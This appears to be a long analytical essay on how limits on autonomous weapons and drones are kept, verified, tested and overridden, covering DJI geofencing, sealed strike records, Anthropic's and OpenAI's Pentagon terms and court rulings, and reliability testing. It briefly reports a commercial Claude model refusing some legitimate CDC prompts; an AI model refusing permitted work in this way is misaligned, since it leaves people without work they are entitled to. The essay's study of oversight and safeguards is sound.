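DJI introduced its geofencing system, GEO, in 2013. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its satellite position with a map, warned the user about restricted zones and would not enter them. A 2015 update let users with verified accounts unlock some zones themselves. To unlock others, they had to apply to DJI and wait for a person to review the request.

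On January 13, 2025, DJI began replacing its restricted zones in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the pilot but does not stop the drone. It had started the same change in Europe a year earlier. In November 2025, DJI (2025) extended the change to its remaining markets and planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026.

DJI gave several reasons. Aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than ten years they had not made geofencing compulsory. They had instead chosen measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast an identifying signal. The old zones around airports didn't always match the official American map. A pilot who had received instant official permission to fly still had to wait for DJI's approval, which could delay police and rescue teams. DJI denied that American politics had played any part.

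The complaints about the map and the delays are serious, but DJI could have loaded the official map and accepted the official permissions automatically while keeping the block. Its argument about responsibility is weaker, because a pilot can be responsible for a flight and still benefit from a barrier against mistakes, as fighter pilots do from Auto GCAS. DJI also said GEO had always been a tool for education, not enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with a drone that refuses to enter a zone. DJI reported no evidence of increased risk in Europe but gave no figures.

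Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* raised a concern about drones under 250 grams, whose owners can turn Remote ID off. The week before, one of these drones had damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. The collision happened before DJI's removal of the block took effect in the US, so it shows that the old system could fail to keep a drone away from an emergency. It also shows that Remote ID may not identify the pilot afterward.

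DJI didn't need to alter the drones' hardware to withdraw the limit. Users connected the flight app to the internet and clicked "Update".

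## Keeping limits in place and proving them to others

DJI could withdraw its no-fly zones because it controlled the software and no longer wanted the limit. An army that owns an armed robot is in much the same position. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that Arkin's comparison of his ethical governor to a steam engine's governor hides a clash of interests.

### When the owner wants the limit gone

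The argument can run like this:

1. A governor keeps working only if the people who control the machine want it to.
2. The owner of a steam engine does want it to, because an engine that runs too fast wrecks itself.
3. An army controls both the robot and its governor, and the governor will sometimes forbid an attack that the army thinks it needs to win a battle.
4. In those cases the army has both the motive and the means to weaken the governor or switch it off.
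5. The governor therefore fails in the cases that matter most.

Matthias concludes that the clash makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed. He also objects to treating ethics as the correction of deviations from a reference action. A steam governor can measure an engine's speed, but no sensor can measure how far an attack is from the right one. Unlike Arkin's governor, a soldier can also refuse an order on grounds of conscience when no written rule forbids the order.

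The second step is less secure than it looks. American steamboat engineers used to hold down the safety valves on their boilers to gain speed, although an explosion could kill them too. In 1852 Congress responded to this conflict between speed and safety by letting federal inspectors put one valve on each boat beyond the crew's control.

The third step is true of only some limits. First World War fighter planes had a gear that kept the machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in front of it, and no pilot had a reason to disconnect it. Armies also want limits that protect their own troops, such as a lock that stops a drone from firing within 300 metres of a friendly position. But they may need to override even that lock in an emergency, since soldiers about to be overrun sometimes call artillery onto their own trench.

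A rough calculation shows when an army gains from keeping a limit. Suppose the limit prevents *m* mistaken attacks, each doing harm *h*, and blocks *b* lawful ones, each worth *c* to the army. If the army treats a share *s* of the harm as its own loss, it gains when *smh* > *bc*. The emblem-recognising software described earlier prevented three mistaken attacks and blocked twenty lawful ones. Suppose a lawful attack is worth 1 unit to the army and a mistaken one does 10 units of harm. If the victims are the army's own soldiers, *s* is 1, and the limit prevents 30 units of loss while giving up 20. If they are foreign civilians and the army counts a fifth of the harm, the limit prevents only 6 units of loss, and the army would rather be without it.

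Courts, allies and voters can raise *s*, but they would have to raise it to two-thirds in this example. People in an army, unlike a single owner, may also disagree about a limit. A general who fears losing an ally's airbases may want one that a crew under fire would gladly remove. Matthias's argument is therefore strongest against a limit that nobody in the chain of command wants. If somebody does want the limit, it matters who can change it.

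### Who holds the key

| Who can relax the limit | Time needed | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seconds | One person's judgement, perhaps under fire |
| Commander | Minutes, if the radio works | A chain of command that wants to win |
| Manufacturer | Days or weeks for new software | A company that depends on its customer |
| Two parties jointly | As long as the slower one takes | That the two don't share a motive |

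An operator who can relax a limit alone can respond to an ambush at once, but the limit restrains the operator little more than an order would. Reserving that power for a commander protects against panic and anger, but not against the whole unit deciding that the limit is too great a disadvantage.

A manufacturer is further from the battle than the army and may care more about its reputation. But it can change the limit against the army's wishes, and a government that relies on the weapon will worry that the company could disable it in wartime. If the company goes bankrupt, there may be nobody who can correct an error in the map.

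Joint control over lifting a limit works only if the two keyholders have different reasons to refuse. Arkin's preferred pair, an operator and a direct superior, may both want the same convoy destroyed. A military lawyer outside the unit, or an officer of the country whose territory the drone is flying over, would be a better second keyholder. The drawback is delay. If the enemy is four minutes away and the lawyer takes ten to answer, the limit stays in place and the troops have to manage without the drone.

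One sensible approach is to give different people the authority to change different limits. The commander could set the area and duration of each mission, within an outer boundary that only two separate parties acting together can change. One person should be able to tighten a limit alone.

All of this assumes that people change limits only through the proper channel. Tampering is any change made outside that channel, and it might be attempted by a crew, a maintenance contractor, an intruder or an enemy who captures the weapon. A designer can make tampering difficult, ensure that it leaves visible traces such as a broken seal, or have the weapon disable itself when it detects interference. These measures work best against someone with little time and no access to the design. An army that owns the weapon has a workshop, the drawings and as many spare weapons as it likes, so a seal will not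 hold it to a limit unless someone else also checks the seal.

### Sealing the record of each attack

A state that wants others to believe in its limits therefore needs evidence it can't secretly alter. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), written on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers, proposes a way to produce such evidence. It assumes a treaty that bans autonomous weapons, except for some that defend against incoming missiles and shells, but permits remotely controlled and semi-autonomous ones. The scheme tries to prove, after an attack, that a person ordered it. It doesn't try to prove that a permitted weapon can't be converted into a banned one, because the conversion could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

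The console records what the operator saw, what commands it received, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record. The codes could be stored in physical keys that the operator and commander must guard, and the weapon would not operate without them.

A "glass box" attached to the console, named for its public design, then stores a *hash* of the record and the time of the command. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A common type has 256 bits and about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a forger testing a trillion altered videos a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to find a match.

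A second glass box on the weapon detects each launch and records the time. The console also sends this box the hash and time stamp just after the command. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically to check that both boxes work and copy their contents into an archive. The organisation therefore has the hashes before anyone knows which attacks will be disputed, but it sees the video only if it has grounds to ask for it.

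A thief who stole the archive would get more than the gibberish that Gubrud and Altmann expected. The hashes would be unreadable, but the time stamps would show when and how often a state had attacked, which an enemy might find useful.

### A strike on a pickup truck

In a hypothetical case, a registered drone fires a missile at a pickup truck on May 3 and kills six farmers. Witnesses say the drone had been circling alone for an hour. A neighbouring state alleges that the drone selected the truck on its own, but the operating state says a person selected it.

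The console's box logged the operator's command at 14:07:10. The drone's box detected the launch at 14:07:12 and received the matching hash a second later. Inspectors copy this data in June, before the allegation reaches them. In August the state gives them the record at their request, and they calculate its hash. If the hash matches the one in the archive, nobody has edited the record since the attack. The inspectors can watch the operator mark the truck and press the button two seconds before the missile launches.

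Suppose instead that an officer has cut four seconds of footage in which children are visible beside the truck. The hash no longer matches, and the state has to explain why. If the drone's box recorded a launch but no console recorded a matching command, the inspectors have strong evidence that the drone fired by itself. If the state claims to have lost the record, the inspectors learn nothing about the attack, so a treaty would need to treat a missing record as a violation.

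The clocks have to agree closely. If the drone's clock runs three seconds slow, its box will record the launch at 14:07:09, a second before the command, and an attack that a person ordered will look autonomous.

Even a perfect match shows the neighbouring state that someone pressed a button, but not that they thought about the decision. Software might have put a red frame around the truck and the word "hostile" beside it, and the operator might have approved forty such frames that day. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to judge targets without relying on machine recognition, and the recording would help an inquiry determine whether this commander did. The keys show which codes the console received, though one officer could have borrowed another's codes. A hash also can't show that a recording was genuine when the box sealed it, and the scheme doesn't help if the drone was never registered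 and carried no box.

An autonomous weapon permitted by a treaty receives no command for each attack, so a state could seal a record of the weapon's limits instead. Before launch, it would submit a hash of a file listing the permitted area, target types and time. After a disputed attack, it would reveal the file, and inspectors could check that it matched the hash and that the strike fell inside the area the commander had set. The state should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, an enemy who obtained the hash could try every plausible set of limits until one matched, and so learn where the weapon was about to be sent.

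### Software and missiles

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers until it expired in February 2026. Each side could see the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, and its inspectors could visit bases and count. A state that wanted a hundred extra missiles needed factories, transport and crews, and it couldn't hide them on the morning of an inspection.

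A prohibited program has no physical form for inspectors to look for, and a technician can copy it to a thousand drones in an afternoon and delete it just as quickly. Inspectors could compare the software on a drone with an approved version, but this would show only what the drone carried that day. They would also have to read the approved version to decide whether it was acceptable, and no army will show its targeting code to a rival who could search it for weaknesses. If part of the code is a neural network, even full access might not reveal what it will do. Gubrud and Altmann called verifying the absence of an autonomous option "virtually impossible" and far too intrusive.

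They had some grounds for optimism. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to check, because most of them have no room for a crew. Autonomous weapons good enough to matter in a war would also need long trials in autonomous mode, and large trials are hard to hide. States also regularly observe the bans on blinding lasers and expanding bullets, which have no verification measures.

The scheme is only a sketch, and it assumes that states will accept inspectors at their consoles. Governments that couldn't agree in Geneva in November even to "negotiate" are unlikely to accept inspectors soon. An army could still adopt the sealed records for its own use, with a court or an auditor holding the hashes, which would give its generals some assurance that crews hadn't edited the evidence.

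### Anthropic's two exceptions

A supplier can also try to limit what an army does with its product. Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms.

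Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but wrote that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered joint research to improve their reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He also said that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and promised to help it change suppliers if it wished.

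Hegseth answered that the department must have "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose, and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The two sides were arguing over who decides how the military may use the models. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no wish to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD.

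President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. He later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

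If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, that arrangement would have been poor, since a unit under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more broadly for the Pentagon that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. But a buyer can avoid that uncertainty by choosing another supplier, as Amodei had suggested, and the designation went much further than that.

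### A promise and a mechanism

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms that caused the dispute as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce them by technical means, see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it had delivered it. If an officer had connected Claude to a drone, the contract would not have stopped the drone, and Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

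Training is closer to a built-in limit because it shapes what a model will refuse. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude rejected some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with it to fix this. The military used a separate version. Anthropic could change that version's behaviour only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use.

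OpenAI, a rival company, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 28. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI relies less on the customer's promise. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that the company operates and can update, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI says this lets it check for itself whether anyone uses the models in prohibited ways.

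The contract wording is weaker than the list. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The US directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause may not cover some autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes won't loosen it. But in the published wording, the only date on this subject is in a sentence about testing. A lawyer would want the same date in the clause on human control, particularly because the directive is being revised.

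The main remaining barrier is that the model runs only in the cloud. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is right for a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio. But a drone with a good link could in principle take its targets from a model in a data centre, and OpenAI's safety software would then have to detect that the model was being used this way.

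OpenAI's limit is still the easier of the two to enforce, because the company can see at least some of what its models do and can intervene. Michael feared Anthropic having this same power, although Anthropic had no such power over its deployed models. An army that wants a supplier's limit to be reliable has to give the supplier a way to stop the system and trust the supplier not to use it at the wrong moment. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

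### Two courts, two answers

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and set aside one of the two designations. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", and the judges replied that the company shapes each new version through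 training and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law on supply chain risks doesn't depend on motive.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice. On the majority's reading, a supplier that openly builds a restriction into its weapons software and refuses to remove it could lose its place in the military supply chain, even if the restriction works exactly as described. The trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly warns of greater uncertainty for contractors.

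Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. The exclusion remains in force until the court rules.

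## Testing whether the limits hold

An army that relies on a limit first has to find out whether it works, no matter who holds the key to it. The US directive requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, including against "adaptive adversaries", but sets no pass mark. The Department of Defense asks only for a standard that fits the harm an unintended engagement could do. Engineers testing the boundary lock on the drone from the first section therefore have to choose an acceptable failure rate themselves and work out how much testing is needed to show that the lock meets it.

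### From a written claim to a retest

Nobody can test the claim that "the lock works", because it doesn't define a failure. A testable claim might be that, when the drone has the correct map and its position estimate is accurate to within 20 metres, the lock keeps the firing circuit open in at least 999 of every 1,000 attempts to release a bomb that would do damage beyond the line. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, treat such a claim as one of three parts of a safety case, along with the evidence from tests and an argument for why results from a test range should hold for the weapon in service. When there are many test results, people can overlook that nobody has made this argument.

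The claim also has to define a trial. If the lock checks its position ten times a second and every check counts, five minutes of level flight count as 3,000 trials, even if the drone never went near the line. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count one trial for each decision a car's safety monitor makes, however many sensor readings went into it. For the lock, a sensible trial is one attempt to fire from a place where the lock ought to refuse. A lock that blocked every shot would pass all of these trials, so the testers need a second claim about how often it blocks a permitted shot. They should record the two kinds of failure separately, because Salako and Muhammad show that combining them can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously overestimate the software's reliability.

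Next, the testers write down the operating conditions, such as speed, height, weather, signal strength and the time since the computer last restarted. They can't try every combination, so they usually group situations in which the lock should behave alike, test a few from each group, and concentrate on the boundaries between groups.

Engineers test components first because these tests are cheap. On a bench, they can feed the receiver recorded signals, cut the power to see whether the relay opens, and restart the clock at minute 14. They can repeat each test thousands of times, but they learn little about how the parts work together. For example, a receiver accurate to five metres may still deliver each position a second late, by which time a drone flying at 30 metres per second has moved another 30 metres.

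Simulation tests the parts together and allows far more trials. If a program runs a 15-minute flight in nine seconds, a hundred computers can run three million flights in just over three days, including flights too dangerous to stage. But a simulator contains only the errors programmed into it. If it gives the receiver random errors of a few metres, it will never reproduce a signal that bounces off a tower block and shifts the drone's apparent position by 60 metres. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares several projects that used simulation. In one, which involved a robot for catching space debris, engineers also used proofs, runtime monitors and physical tests, but the transfer from simulation to hardware was still an open problem.

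Field trials use the real drone, real weather and a real crew, who may enter the wrong map coordinates. These trials are slow and expensive, so there are few of them. The Navy's trials of the Hornet's collision-avoidance system, described earlier, covered 177 test points. Test ranges are also artificial settings that usually have good satellite reception and no civilians.

In the next stage, a separate team plays the enemy and tries to make the drone fire across the line, for instance with false navigation signals. The team has to be free to surprise the crew. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes tests of Aegis, the US Navy's system for tracking and shooting down aircraft, in which crews could work out roughly what was coming and when. The threats came only from a predictable area, and other aircraft left just before each one. If a good opposing team fails to defeat the lock, the test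 shows only that this team couldn't do it in the time it had.

Testers must repeat some of this work after every change. The directive requires them to check that a software change has not weakened critical safety features and to look for any new operating states. If a change alters how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole weapon may need new operational tests. An unchanged weapon can also need retesting if the enemy buys a new jammer or the army moves the weapon from a desert to a city.

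### Three thousand clean trials

If the lock fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, that value is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this 3/*n* rule to surgeons who report no complications after a run of operations. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

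| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Time needed at one trial every ten minutes, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 weeks |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 7 months |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 57 years |

By this rule, even 177 identical trials without a failure would show only that a system fails less than about once in 59 attempts. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 1,000, and testers would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. If engineers repair the fault instead, the earlier trials no longer count because they tested a different lock.

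Butler and Finelli of NASA did a similar calculation for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the software failed on average once in a billion ten-hour flights, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Extrapolating from debugging progress doesn't help much. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. Even if that trend had continued, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the required reliability would have taken about 340,000 years.

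A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough for a lock that has to refuse 200 shots a year, since it would fail about once in five years. In a large fleet whose locks have to refuse 20,000 shots a year, the same rate would mean about twenty failures a year.

All these figures depend on trials that resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes it a formal condition that each kind of test case come up as often as it would in service. Suppose the lock fails once in 50 attempts when the satellite signal is weak and never otherwise. If the signal is weak in one of every ten attempts in service, the lock fails once in 500 attempts overall, twice the permitted rate. But if the signal is weak in only one of every hundred trials on the desert range, the lock has a 55% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If weak signals were as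 common in the trials as in service, that chance would be about 0.25%.

Trials may also depend on one another. Ten attempts on the same flight share the same weather, satellites and map, so 3,000 attempts on 300 flights may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials. Salako and Muhammad call the assumption of independence "only approximate, at best" for a car's monitor, which makes one decision after another on the same road.

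Manufacturers can also tune a system to pass. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) suggests assuming that they have. A lock that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials. If a manufacturer submits ten such versions and reports only the best result, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. An inspector should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed.

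Learned components make it harder to choose the trials. Testers can reasonably expect the lock to treat two points well outside the line alike, so they need to test only one. They can't assume this about a neural network that recognises tanks, because two photographs that look the same to a person may produce different answers. Retraining the network can change its answers anywhere, including on images it used to get right. Richard and colleagues add that an AI agent with a memory can change its behaviour while its software version stays the same, so no recorded change prompts a retest. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that such agents weaken all eight main assumptions behind those practices. They reasoned mainly from the properties of the systems and ran no experiments, so their review doesn't show how often these agents fail.

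A failure rate estimated from random trials does not apply when an enemy is looking for ways to cause the failure. Suppose one signal pattern in ten million makes the receiver report a false position. Three million random trials would probably miss it, but an enemy who finds the pattern will send it every time, and the failure rate on those missions will be close to 100%. A purchaser should therefore never accept a single reliability figure for a lock. The purchaser needs one figure for ordinary use and a separate account of what the opposing team tried, how long it had and how much it knew about the design.

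### What a proof adds

Engineers can use proof to cover every case instead of a sample, as Dennis and colleagues did with the consequence engine. They could prove that the program in the drone's lock keeps the relay open whenever the stored position is outside the rectangle. That would settle the question for the program, because software doesn't wear out and, as Butler and Finelli put it, is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are manageable only if engineers design the system with them in mind, which is another reason to put the lock on its own small processor.

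Testers still have to check the map, the receiver and the relay. The specification may also be wrong, and a program proven to meet it will then do the wrong thing.

Designers and testers can overlook ordinary events, such as crossing the international date line. In February 2007, F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan lost their navigation and much of their communications when their computers failed at the line. They followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. Had they been alone or in bad weather, the Air Force might have lost several of its newest fighters at once. A spare computer running the same program would not have helped.

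The boundary lock could go wrong at the same place. Many programs store longitude as a number that rises to +180 degrees and then jumps to −180. Suppose the drone's rectangle straddles the jump, with one edge at +179.95 and the other at −179.95. If the program sorts the edges from smaller to larger and allows firing anywhere between them, the drone can fire anywhere in a strip around the planet except inside the rectangle. If the specification says "between the smaller and the larger longitude", an engineer can prove that the program meets it despite the fault. Three thousand trials in Nevada would miss the fault, which a tester could find with one trial at the edge of the coordinate system.

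### Normal accidents and careful organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some accidents would always escape this kind of foresight. His theory of *normal accidents* concerns systems that are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so a fault in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a control-room light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Operators misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water. Automated systems that react to each other can fail in the same way, as in the US stock-market crash of May 2010.

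Perrow argued that such systems need both central and local control. They are tightly coupled, so a small mishap has to be contained at once, which requires central control. But they are also complex, and only the people nearest the fault can work out what is happening. Since no organisation can fully provide both kinds of control, he concluded that accidents are inevitable, though they may be rare. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact. The drone's lock, for example, adds a second receiver, a relay and perhaps an override.

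Researchers who study *high-reliability organisations* reply that some organisations manage both. Their main examples are the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines, which have run complex and dangerous equipment for decades with very good safety records. These organisations defer to whoever knows the equipment best, study small failures before they become large ones, and give authority to the people on the spot when something goes wrong.

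The disagreement is hard to settle, because a good record may reflect skill or luck, and Perrow never said how often normal accidents should happen. The optimistic view fits autonomous weapons less well, because high reliability depends on experienced people who notice something odd and depart from the procedure, and no such person is present when a drone is flying out of radio contact. Carrier crews also learn from thousands of similar launches, but a drone's crew has little time to learn how it behaves if its software changes every month. An army can still follow both schools' advice. Following Perrow, it can keep the lock separate from the drone's other software, and following the high-reliability school, it can have crews report every shot the lock blocks for no clear reason.

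### Accidents that begin in the contract

Ding argues that both theories start too late in a weapon's life, after the military has put it into service. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90% of the decisions that affected safety came at the concept stage. The US military has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which a contractor writes down the requirements, designs the system, builds it and tests it, in that order. Its operators don't try it until near the end, when changing the design is difficult and expensive.

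In 1991 a Patriot missile-defence battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Its software lost timing precision the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding points out that this was not a mysterious interaction of the kind Perrow describes, and that better discipline in the battery would not have cured it. Somebody had failed to ask the crews how they used the machine. (He makes a similar case about the allied aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003.)

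Ding also reinterprets the Vincennes disaster, which killed all 290 people on the Iranian airliner. Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported it descending. Years earlier Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with similar systems, had argued for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so the crew had to compare altitudes in their heads during a fight. Arkin blames "scenario fulfilment", as the official inquiries did, but Ding cites later studies that put more weight on clumsy displays and too much information. The Navy's 153-page report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

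On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the ship's navigation system to a backup mode, which removed some built-in safeguards and let crew at several stations take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. US accident investigators concluded that the touch-screen controls had made such errors more likely.

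Ding traces these controls to a contract that the Navy announced in 2008. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use equipment. Crews regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident, and ignored warnings they couldn't interpret. The captain had become used to the backup mode partly because he didn't understand some of the automatic functions. When the Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

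The other theories also explain part of this case, since the crew were exhausted and poorly trained and the strait was crowded. But Ding argues persuasively that a confusing design came first and made both problems worse. A safeguard that passes every trial in normal mode does not protect a crew that spends its time in backup mode, so testers need to find out how people will use the weapon in practice, including which safeguards they will switch off.

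Ding's wider claim is less certain. He chose accidents already cited as examples of the older theories, which makes the comparison fairer. But he didn't count systems that the military bought in the same way and that had no accident. His positive example is software that Kessel Run, the Air Force's own development unit, built in short cycles with its users. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, a surge in flights overloaded the software, and the team fixed it within 12 hours. This was a single operation, and a planning error there would have diverted an aircraft, whereas an error in a weapon's lock can kill people. Ding himself doubts that continuous releases suit nuclear command systems.

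Rapid releases also conflict with statistical testing, because three weeks of trials can't finish if a contractor changes the lock every week. It makes sense to revise displays and controls often, with crews involved from the start, but to keep the lock unchanged on its separate processor.

### Less time and fewer testers

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees tests of major US weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals such as the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet by POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the cuts. Hegseth said that the cuts would save $300 million a year and that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons to troops (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff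 at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office*, 2025).

The best evidence on the effects comes from Congress's audit office, GAO. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the test office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of that fall reflects programs that had merged or ended rather than weaker scrutiny, as Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) noted. The remaining staff told GAO that they had too many programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. This warning is based on the staff's judgement, not on a count of faulty weapons. The test office, DOT&E, wrote in its *FY 2025 Annual Report*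 (2026) that it had continued its mission of ensuring adequate testing.

The 2023 directive still requires testing for every autonomous weapon, whether or not DOT&E oversees the program. But a weapon that leaves DOT&E's oversight list loses an independent check, and the service that wants the weapon judges its own tests. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that ordered faster adoption of AI, also called for standard test methods within 120 days and a plan that should include an AI test range, if Congress funds it. The methods and the range will do little good without people who know how to use them.

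There is a serious case for fielding autonomous weapons quickly. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats it as familiar from Ukraine that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do. In November 2026 Hegseth issued new guidance to shorten the approval of weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Suppose an autonomous weapon would save two soldiers a week. Delaying it for ten more weeks of trials would mean 20 more deaths, so the trials are justified only if they can be expected to save more than 20 lives, for example through a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would kill over 200 people. The trials may well not be justified for a gun that fires at small drones over an empty field, but they could easily be justified for a weapon that hunts vehicles near a town.

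An army can also begin with a few weapons, used under supervision and away from civilians, and extend their use as they complete more missions without incident. Richard and colleagues suggest making the approval expire when the evidence gets old, so that somebody has to renew it. When the lock blocks a shot, nobody sees where the bomb would have landed, so testers have to reconstruct it from the drone's records, as Salako and Muhammad describe for cars that brake before a collision. Successful missions over empty fields also don't test how the weapon behaves over a town.

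## Keeping a human able to intervene

Tests can show that a lock seldom fails, but when one does, somebody has to stop the weapon. The harm depends on how long that takes and how much the weapon can fire in the meantime.

Suppose a supervised missile launcher guards a base against enemy vehicles. Its software starts classifying delivery lorries on a nearby road as enemy, and the launcher opens fire. The supervisor has to complete five steps, and the times given for them are illustrative.

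| Step | What it involves | What can slow it down | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Seeing that something is wrong | Other screens to watch, delayed video | 20 |
| Understand | Working out that the targets are lorries | Unclear displays, conflicting reports | 30 |
| Decide | Choosing to halt the launcher | Doubt, or a need for permission | 15 |
| Act | Finding and using the stop control | Menus, a busy radio channel | 5 |
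| Take effect | Waiting for the launcher to obey | A slow link, a missile already in flight | 10 |

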